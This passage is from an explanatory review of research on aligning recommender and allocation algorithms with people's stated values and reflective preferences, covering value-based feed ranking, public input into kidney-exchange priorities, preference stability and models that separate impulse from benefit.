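The researchers developed the method for harder decisions, such as how to allocate housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The city had more than 66,000 homeless people on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials at the city's homeless services agency told the team that they struggled to turn their value judgments into an allocation policy. The team used past data to generate policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation, and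 officials can compare these policies in pairs. So far, the evidence that the method beats earlier ones comes from synthetic data.

### Ranking a feed by stated values

It's much less obvious which attributes should count when ranking hundreds of posts in a social media feed than when comparing the knee patient's two options on three attributes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the Schwartz values, a list of 19 basic human values from cross-cultural psychology.

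The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged these values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict. The circle has four broad regions: concern for others, stability, personal success and openness to change.

The language model GPT-4o first reads a post, including its images and links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Its instructions contain Schwartz's definitions and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. The user then sets a weight from −1 to 1 for each value, either with sliders or through a questionnaire. Finally, the system multiplies each of the post's scores by the matching weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. This total is again a dot product, and the method is multi-attribute utility with values as the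 attributes.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5, power to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about a fundraiser for a sick neighbour might score 5 on caring and 1 on achievement, for a weighted total of 5.5. A boast about a promotion might score 6 on achievement and 3 on power, for a total of 3 − 3 = 0. A weather forecast also gets 0. When posts tie, the system keeps the order in which X showed them.

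GPT-4o gives a post a 0 for a value both when the value is absent and when the post contradicts it. If a user sets tolerance to 1, tolerant posts rise to the top, but an intolerant post gets the same tolerance score as a weather forecast. Users also can't set conditions with the sliders, such as wanting caring posts only when the subject is politics.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's score differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07, so the model was slightly better than a typical person at predicting the group's view.

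### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X let a browser extension collect posts from their feeds. They filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and the researchers ranked each person's posts by one of that person's top values. Each participant then saw the top twenty posts from this ranking next to the top twenty in X's own order, without labels, and judged which feed contained more content reflecting the value.

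Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised caring 89.7% of the time, but self-directed action only 62.0% of the time. Their accuracy for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting other people, was 47.1%, no better than chance.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one slider, others could move up to two, three, four or five, and one group could move all 19. All participants then tried to tell their own feed from X's in four new pairs. They succeeded in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% among people who changed one slider and 61.5% among those who changed several.

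The drop in recognition from one slider to several is a tentative finding, because the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after the main one. The main analysis tested whether recognition fell steadily with each extra slider and found no significant effect.

Lucky guesses also inflate these percentages. If people who didn't recognise their feed guessed with a 50% chance of being right, a success rate of 63.4% means that they recognised it in about 27% of trials. The same calculation gives about 45% for one slider and 23% for several. These results are still evidence that the sliders work, but most users who adjust several values probably can't see the effect clearly in twenty posts.

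The researchers also compared the order of the new feeds with X's order, using 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move every slider. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The mean was 0.06, so two posts came in the same order in both feeds only about 53% of the time.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. Tau alone isn't enough to show that, because a randomly shuffled feed would also have a tau close to 0. The content of the feeds is better evidence, since pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, while users set their sliders to strengthen concern for others far more than personal success.

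Even perfect recognition would show only that the sliders have a visible effect. Participants didn't have to say which feed they would rather use, and each took part in a single session. Someone who asks for more achievement may correctly identify a feed full of colleagues' promotions and feel worse after reading it. The researchers say it would take a longer study to find out whether people choose such feeds over engagement-based ones and how their behaviour changes.

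People may not want a feed to match their values in life. Someone who puts duty first may still open X to read jokes. The slider settings correlated only moderately with the questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average.

Ranking by stated values can also narrow what people see, much as ranking by stated preferences removed tweets from the other political side in the Twitter audit. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move any value in their own feed from its usual level in other people's feeds. The designer would then be overriding users' stated wishes based on a judgment about what they ought to see.

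### Whose list of values, and whose reading?

Nineteen values may be too few. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension with 78, drawn from six existing lists. Three of the lists are classics of social science, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and three concern online platforms, including Stray and colleagues' list for recommenders. The extension scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on each value the user has selected, multiplies the scores by the user's weights and re-sorts the feed within five to ten seconds.

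The six lists contained 145 values. The team first removed those that no single post can express, such as diversity of content and control over the recommender, which left 111. Diversity is a property of a whole feed, so a system that scores posts one at a time can't represent it. The team then merged values that often appeared in the same posts. They concede that this can combine values some people would consider distinct.

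Ten of the 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a single list. In a larger experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes re-ranking their feeds with either the full library or one of the six lists. People in the single-list groups named values that were missing from their list, and 55 of their 84 responses had a counterpart in the full library. People with the full library adjusted about 38 values on average, almost half of the total, and probably made some of those choices hastily given the ten minutes they had.

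The experiment also showed that the weight people give a value depends on what else is on the list. People who had only the list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group could express what they meant more precisely through values such as tolerance and compassion. This explanation is plausible, but it means a designer can't treat 0.50 as a measure of how much people care about equality.

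Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that Alexandria, unlike Schwartz's circle, doesn't record which values conflict. Their users tended to avoid raising opposite values together, though the pattern was weak. However, their sliders move independently, so a user can ask for more tradition and more independent thought at once without any warning that the two may have opposing effects on the feed.

Both systems also rely on a language model to decide which values a post expresses, and readers often disagree about this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X on the Schwartz values. Agreement between two readers on a post's strongest values averaged 0.201, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, even though participants had passed a short training course.

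One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But they disagreed about whether it expressed humility, presumably because some read it as a reminder not to judge others too quickly.

The measure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Most posts express few values, so two readers who each notice a different faint value score slightly below 0, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. Comparisons between raters are more informative than the score alone. GPT-4o without extra training scored 0.165 for agreement with individual readers, which is lower than the readers' agreement with each other.

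This test measures something different from the earlier check, in which GPT-4o came closer to the group average than a typical person did, so the results only seem to contradict each other. A model can predict an average well and still be poor at predicting how the particular user who set the sliders reads a post.

Epstein and colleagues raised agreement to 0.294 by training the model further on posts where readers largely agreed. They then asked each person 25 calibration questions and adjusted the predictions to that person's answers, which raised agreement to 0.334. They also found that for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in posts. A feed built on stated values may therefore need to account for what a user means by "achievement" as well as how much of it she wants.

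### Kidney-exchange weights from the public

People's stated values can also guide decisions about others. In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software proposes the swaps, and surgeons can reject a match. Committees usually set the software's priorities, often by ad hoc methods that outsiders can't follow. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the priorities could come from the public instead.

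The researchers began by asking 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which to ignore. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. They kept these three attributes and dropped the rest, including whether a patient has dependents.

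Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These options make eight kinds of patient, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

To turn the 8,092 answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule in another form. Each kind of patient has a score p, and the probability that a person chooses patient i over patient j is

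P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the answers. Only their ratios matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, drank rarely, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, drank rarely, cancer | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, drank rarely, healthy | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 0.036 |
| 70, drank rarely, cancer | 0.024 |
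| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236). This doesn't mean they consider the first patient four times as important. If nearly everyone preferred one patient to another, even slightly, the ratio of the two patients' scores would be very large. Participants also never compared groups, so their answers don't show whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

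For this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. For example, if one patient can swap donors with either of two others, either swap gives two transplants, and the scores determine which of the two others has to wait.

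Using the scores only to break ties had large effects in simulations of five years of matching. Without the scores, every kind of patient found a match about 62% of the time. With them, the most favoured kind found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured, though the overall rate stayed about the same. Almost all of the change was among patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types.

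The exact scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the software matched patients in almost the same proportions. This is reassuring, because people's choices are better evidence of an order than of exact weights. But it also means the initial choice of attributes mattered a great deal, since the order could have been very different if the team had kept dependents and dropped drinking.

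Freedman and colleagues don't recommend these weights for real patients. Their participants were online workers who had no expert advice, for instance about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and others affected.

### Models that vote, and groups that differ

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores, which hides disagreements between people. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept people's views separate. They worked with a service that transports donated food and has to balance fairness against efficiency when it matches donations with recipients. Each stakeholder built a computational model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf.

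The result of such a vote depends on the counting method. Suppose five models rank three food pantries for a delivery. Two models, built by drivers, put the nearby North pantry first, then East, then the distant South. Two others, built by recipients, reverse that order because South has the greatest need. The fifth ranks East first, then South, then North.

If only first choices count, North and South tie with two votes each and East comes last with one. A common alternative, the Borda count, gives two points for a first place and one for a second. East wins with 6 points, against 5 for South and 4 for North. The Borda count favours a compromise that ranks fairly high in most models, and choosing this method is a value judgment that none of the five models contains.

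Participants in the food-donation project felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. *WeBuildAI* also reports that the process improved the distribution of donations and the perceived fairness of the procedure, and exposed inconsistencies in the organisation's decisions.

Recommender designers rarely involve people in this way. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, point out that designers usually choose the goals themselves and involve users mainly to evaluate the result, which limits a system to values the designers have thought of. They want users, creators and others affected to help design the system from the start. By that standard, value sliders give users only part of the control, because researchers still choose which values to include.

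A system can look for groups of people with similar priorities, instead of using one model for everyone or one per person. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people in a society agree on what each value means but fall into groups that weight the values differently. Their algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats the two steps. It also tries to keep the groups distinct, because two groups with almost the same priorities would be little more useful than one.

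They tested this on survey answers from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights, with almost all the weight on comfort, matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. Splitting the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised the figure to 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost.

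The gain of about four percentage points is modest, but the groups make sense. Business travellers were much more common in the group that valued time, and shoppers in the group that valued low cost, although the algorithm had no information about why anyone was travelling. A planner who used the single set of weights would have missed both groups.

The evidence that travellers share the same meaning of each value is weaker. The researchers defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains, without asking travellers what it meant to them. They let the algorithm set the relative weight of the two when they conflicted, which happened in 28% of cases. This flexibility may explain some of comfort's apparent popularity. The number of groups was also partly a judgment call. The researchers' own index favoured two, but they chose three because it represented travellers noticeably better.

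### When people answer differently the next day

All of these methods assume that people would give the same answer tomorrow as they do today. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with choices between kidney patients. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used different patient attributes.

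When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals almost never changed their minds. On the pairs that divided people, participants gave their own more common answer about 86% to 90% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. If a person gives one answer 86% of the time and her answers on different days are independent, her answers on any two days will differ about 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

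Close calls seem to explain people's changed answers better than carelessness does. The researchers estimated each person's weights and found that the smaller the gap between two patients' weighted sums, the more often the person's answer changed. On the divisive pairs in the second study, people also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual ones.

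People's overall priorities also seemed to shift. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even an artificial participant that followed fixed rules reached only 88.6% agreement. The comparison probably also makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy.

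These studies used small online samples, mostly of Americans, and the answers did not affect who received a kidney. Doctors or patients might be more or less consistent. The studies also can't show whether people were indifferent, unsure or really changing their minds. Distinguishing these would require a model of how people reach such judgments.

Unstable answers are a particular problem for comparison questions because the most informative ones are often close calls. If the knee patient's true weight on pain relief is about 0.6, the second question would settle her treatment, but she could hardly answer it. An aid that treated her answer as certain could rule out her true weights because of a passing mood. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore concludes that designers should consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before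 adapting questions to earlier answers.

Pooling many people's answers reduces the problem. The kidney scores imply that about 60% of people would choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker. If each person wavers independently, a second survey of 289 people would probably find the same majority. A personal decision aid, or a model that votes on one person's behalf, has no other people's answers to average out the noise. Pooling can also obscure stable minority views.

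A designer can ask the hardest questions again on another day, or let people answer that they can't decide. Whether this is worth the trouble depends partly on who bears the consequences. If the knee patient wavers because the two treatments are almost equally good by her own standards, she loses little whichever she chooses. A survey participant may be just as indifferent between two kidney patients, but the choice still matters to those patients. Boerstler and colleagues therefore argue that policies on such matters shouldn't rely on studies that never check whether people's answers change.

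## Models that separate choice from benefit

Clicks and survey answers often conflict, as they did in the Twitter audit. Some researchers respond by changing the user model, which is the system's assumptions about how a person's wants, beliefs and limits produce her choices. They drop revealed preference and assume that people act partly on impulse. A system can then try to estimate how much of a choice came from impulse and how much from expected benefit.

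### The two-self model

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest eats them all almost without noticing. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but she was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

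In this model, the platform's owners are as well-intentioned as the host. They want users to be happy and ignore profit, but they can observe only how long people stay.

The user in the model has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while System 2 looks ahead. The researchers chose these names because they are vivid, and they don't rely on the wider psychological theory that the names come from. Four numbers describe someone watching short videos:

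- p is the chance that a video appeals to System 1, in which case she watches the next one without deciding to.
- q is the chance, after each video, that System 2 is still interested in watching more.
- v is the average value of a video to System 2 while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one video takes.

A session starts with a worthwhile part. Her interest ends after each video with probability 1 − q, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each video brings a net gain of v − W. After that, System 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to appeal to System 1. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average. If p is 0.5, for example, she leaves at once half the time, watches one extra video a quarter of the time, two an eighth of the time and so on, which averages out at one. The extra videos are worth nothing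 to System 2, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking the overrun into account. If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open it and both figures are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The table shows what happens as the videos become more "moreish", the researchers' word for content with a high p.

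| p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its videos more moreish, sessions double in length, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy social media users who abruptly announce that they are deleting their accounts. They also prove that when only moreishness (p) varies, the value that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

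Suppose the platform improves its videos instead, so that p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 5/6. The expected length and expected utility are then both 6. Raising p to 0.5 produced the same expected length but an expected utility of only 4. An experiment comparing average session lengths can't distinguish these two changes, however many users take part.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. If funnier videos are harder to stop watching and also worth more, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length rises throughout, to nearly 14 videos, so engagement is a good guide to utility only up to p = 0.5.

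Engagement can also be a poor guide to utility when impulse plays no part. A cooking channel might stretch a recipe over ten videos, with v = 1.4, q = 0.9 and p = 0. Its viewers watch 10 videos and get a utility of 4, less than the 5 they would get from five better videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content with the longest sessions is not the content with the highest utility, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does almost as well as maximising utility.

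### Evidence beyond session length

A platform can learn more by counting its visitors, because people differ in what their time is worth elsewhere (W). With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a user's expected utility is 10 − 6W when p is 0.5 and 10 − 9W when p is 0.8. People therefore visit if their W is below about 1.67 in the first case, but only if it is below about 1.11 in the second, more moreish case. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 drives away everyone with a W between those two values and lengthens the average session from 6 videos to 9 among those who still come. A manager who looks only at average session length will see a 50% improvement and miss the lost visitors.

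Surveys are another source of information, though platforms get few answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using those answers to find out where engagement is a reliable signal, rather than to rank every video. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did. Minimising the difference would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has no time on it to regret.

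Break reminders can both reduce impulsive use and help detect it. In the model, a feed that mixes types of content behaves like the average of those types. Suppose every tenth item is a break that has no value, never appeals to System 1 and doesn't end System 2's interest. In a feed with p = 0.8, the breaks shorten the average session from 9 items to about 8.1 and raise utility from 1 to about 1.9. In a feed with p = 0, they lower utility from 5 to about 4.4. If many people leave right after a break, they were probably staying out of impulse.

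The number of options on the screen also affects how likely the user is to be tempted. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. The number that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception, because a user who fears being drawn in may become pickier when she has more to choose from.

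The paper contains no data on real users. Its model also leaves out habits that build up over time, and it assumes that people correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to them on average. That last assumption matters for the remedies because someone who always underestimates the overrun would keep coming back even when her visits made her worse off, and the harm would not show up in the number of visitors.

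### Enrichment and temptation

The two-self model concerns how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item they choose, which suits Netflix or YouTube better than a feed of posts that take seconds to read. In their model, each option has an enrichment, meaning what the user genuinely wants to get out of it, and a temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

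choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a low λ describes someone who gives in easily. She chooses among the recommended items and one outside option, which is whatever else she could be doing. The scores below use invented numbers and a λ of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 10 | 1 | 3.25 |
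| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Outside option: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.50 |
| Outside option: exam revision | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |

Suppose she would otherwise gamble. The lecture is the most enriching item, but if the system recommends it, she gambles anyway and gets 0. Even the cat videos would give her 2, and the science show, which is tempting enough to keep her from gambling, would give her 6.

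Adding the cat videos to a list that already contains the science show makes her worse off, because she picks them and gets 2 instead of 6. If people always chose what was best for them, an extra option could make them worse off only through the time they spent looking at it.

If she would otherwise revise for an exam, the science show is a bad recommendation because it keeps her from revising, and her benefit is 6 instead of 9. The system would do better to recommend the lecture, which she will ignore, or nothing. Outside options also affected what one of the researchers watched. They ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later, but they later watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

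To choose a recommendation, the system calculates

expected enrichment = P(she picks the item) × item's enrichment + P(she doesn't) × average enrichment of the outside options

Anwar and colleagues prove that a greedy strategy, which recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment at each step, is the best strategy over the whole sequence, so the system doesn't need to plan ahead. In the example, the science show gives her an enrichment of 6 every evening, while the lecture gives her 9 on evenings when she would otherwise revise and 0 on evenings when she would gamble. The lecture is the better recommendation if she would revise on more than two evenings in three.

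The proof requires a system that knows everything about the user and her options except which outside option she has at that moment. It also requires her tastes to stay fixed, so the result does not count any benefit from a recommendation that gradually teaches her to enjoy lectures.

### Estimating what tempts people

Nobody can observe enrichment or temptation directly, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them by comparing people's choices with their ratings. They assume people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing it, because rating usually involves more reflection.

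Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings. The cat videos then have a choice score of 7.25 and a rating score of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75. Given the weights and both scores, we can solve two equations to recover the enrichment of 2 and the temptation of 9. Real platforms don't know the weights, so the algorithm estimates them along with enrichment and temptation. Like matrix factorisation, it describes users and items by short vectors, but with separate vectors for enrichment and temptation.

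The platform also has to ask users how enriching their time elsewhere is. Gambling and revision have the same choice score in the table, so a log of her choices would look the same whether she left to gamble or to revise.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about ratings. If the weights were reversed, the same two scores would mean that the cat videos had an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2. It's plausible that people usually rate more thoughtfully than they choose. But someone may give five stars to a film that bored her because critics admire it, and the system would then count the film's prestige as enrichment.

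Anwar and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate users' traits from their past behaviour. When the platform's items were generally more enriching and less tempting than the outside options, ranking by clicks or temptation beat ranking by ratings or enrichment because it kept users away from the less enriching outside options. When the outside options were more enriching, ranking by clicks or ratings kept users away from them.

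The team also used MovieLens, a public dataset of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated this from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation had not affected the ratings. They then fitted their model to these data and used it to simulate 50 rounds of viewing, in which their algorithm again beat ranking by ratings or clicks.

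This is weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests, because the viewers were simulated using the same model of behavior that the algorithm was designed around. The test therefore can't show whether real viewers behave that way, or whether the algorithm's recommendations would make them better off.

### Return visits as a sign of benefit

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, ignore what people do during a session and look at when they come back. The researchers, who work at Meta, reason that a useful session gives someone a lasting reason to return, while a merely moreish one has an effect that soon fades. They consider it unrealistic that users in the two-self model either visit or stay away entirely, so they let the rate of visits rise and fall:

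visit rate = base rate + Σ over past visits (a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t))

Here t is the time since a past visit. On average, each visit directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through benefit. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁ and the benefit effect at the slower rate b₂. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, and seismologists use similar models for aftershocks.

In the experiments, b₁ was usually 4 and b₂ was 1. If time is measured in days, a moreish session with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1 immediately adds 1.7 visits per day to the rate, while a useful one with a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4 adds 0.8. A day later, the moreish session adds only 0.07 and the useful one 0.15. Each session directly triggers half a visit on average, so the two differ only in when those visits tend to happen.

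Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, visit times contain enough information to separate the two effects. The effects must fade at different speeds, the sessions must differ enough in content, and what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. A recommender that updates itself after every visit may well break the last condition.

In tests on synthetic data, ranking items by estimated benefit achieved the highest utility possible in the set-up. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and benefit, which stood in for engagement, achieved roughly half as much even when the two were only slightly at odds. But the method needed a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which a real person visiting ten times a day would take 280 years to produce. The researchers suggest that a platform could pool data from similar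 users, which would make the method more practical but the estimates less personal.

The method also attributes any lasting effect to System 2, so a compulsive habit that brought someone back for months could look like a sign of great value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning to a platform that isn't meeting their goals. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention generally go together, and expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement, even if the model is only roughly right. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that with moreish content.

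### When to make no recommendation

A recommendation can do harm even if the user isn't tempted by it. The travel framework in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* guards against this by checking each outing's probable benefit and expected regret. If no outing passes, the framework recommends nothing and the user has to find something herself.

The probability that she benefits depends on how accurately the system estimates her utility. The restaurant across town from the earlier example has an estimated net utility of 0.5. The system models its errors as a bell curve that narrows as she gives feedback on more outings. After one outing, the standard deviation is 1 and the probability that she benefits is 69%. After 16 outings, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the probability is 98%. A system that required a probability of 90% would recommend the restaurant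 after 16 outings but not after one.

Uğurel and Yabe tested their framework on 250 artificial travellers in an artificial city. Some travellers looked for the highest utility, while others stuck to habits or took the first acceptable option. The recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 simulated days, and the researchers compared the results on day 60.

| Policy | Average net utility | Trips with negative utility | Recommendations withheld |
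|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| Probability of benefit at least 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Expected regret at most 0.94 | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

In this simulation, each of the two rules closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of the travellers' preferences. The standard recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than they would have been without it, and the limit on regret reduced this to 31.3%. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left 27.8% worse off, partly because it didn't allow for traffic.

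Stricter rules weren't always better. When the system required a probability of at least 0.9, it never recommended anything, so it withheld good suggestions from the travellers as well as bad ones. The limit on regret worked best when it was loose.

These figures depend on how the researchers modelled travellers. The ranking of the policies held in 34 of 35 checks with different settings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings. But a real platform would need estimates of each person's travel costs, which it may not have.

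*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to social media. It pairs a module that earns points when users accept recommendations with another that loses points when sessions run long. In simulations of users who act partly from habit and partly in pursuit of goals, the pair reduced addictive behaviour, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use.

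### Is the reflective self the true one?

Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that they treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Their conclusions depend heavily on this choice. Suppose each video in the overrun gives the user a momentary pleasure worth c, which System 2 disregards. If that pleasure counts in full, her expected utility in the first example becomes

5 − (1 − c) × p/(1 − p)

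When c is 0, making the videos more moreish leaves her worse off, as before. When c is 1, her utility is 5 however moreish they are. When c is 1.5, her utility is 7 when p is 0.8, and the platform would serve her best by making its videos as hard to resist as it can. The platform can't learn from session data how much her momentary pleasure ought to count.

There are reasons to side with the reflective self. People often regret giving in to an impulse but seldom regret resisting one. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

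The most direct evidence comes from *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 participants, the paper compares recommenders built to target people's actual preferences with recommenders built to target their ideal preferences, meaning what they would like to want to choose. Targeting ideal preferences led to somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent.

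This result is evidence against the suspicion that people only claim to hold their ideal preferences, because they could have found their ideal recommendations dull and said so. But "Was your time well spent?" prompts people to judge reflectively. Someone who has just enjoyed an hour of cat videos may answer no because she thinks she ought to, so the experiment can't fully settle whether reflective judgment or enjoyment is the right standard.

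Reflective choices also have faults, which a system that always favored them would inherit. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of online DVD rentals in which customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them. Temptation may have disrupted their plans, or they may have queued serious films while imagining a free evening, and known better what they needed once they came home tired from work. The kidney studies found that people's considered answers change from day to day, and in the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preferences removed much of the political content from the other side.

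A related objection is that such systems are paternalistic. The user picks the cat videos, and the platform decides that she really wants the science show. Critics of paternalism can accept that people make mistakes and still deny that a company is entitled to correct them, especially using a model they have never seen.

Anwar and colleagues reply that they add no moral standard and only help people reach goals that temptation obscures. They compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices if people remain free to choose otherwise. They also argue that every recommender has to serve one self or the other, so choosing one isn't really paternalistic.

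Ranking by engagement isn't neutral, because a platform that fills the screen with whatever is hardest to resist is also influencing the outcome. But that doesn't justify trusting any particular estimate of what the user wants on reflection. If the estimate is wrong, she gets neither what tempts her nor what she values.

Anwar and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to let users choose at the start between an enrichment-based recommender and an engagement-based one. They predict that users would always choose enrichment because the reflective self makes the choice, so the choice can't show which self deserves priority. It would still matter as consent, just as it matters whether a smoker asked her friend to hide her cigarettes or the friend hid them without being asked.

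Consent at the start doesn't help detect the system's later mistakes. If she keeps ignoring the science show, the system may treat this as more evidence of temptation when she just dislikes the show. She needs a way to correct it, such as a switch between the two recommenders that she can use at any time. Without one, she may have to steer the algorithm by engaging less, a strategy that *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that voluntary tools also produce useful evidence. If more and more people turn on break reminders while a platform is optimising for engagement, the platform can infer that it is probably making them worse off.

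## Models of bias, heuristics and limited attention

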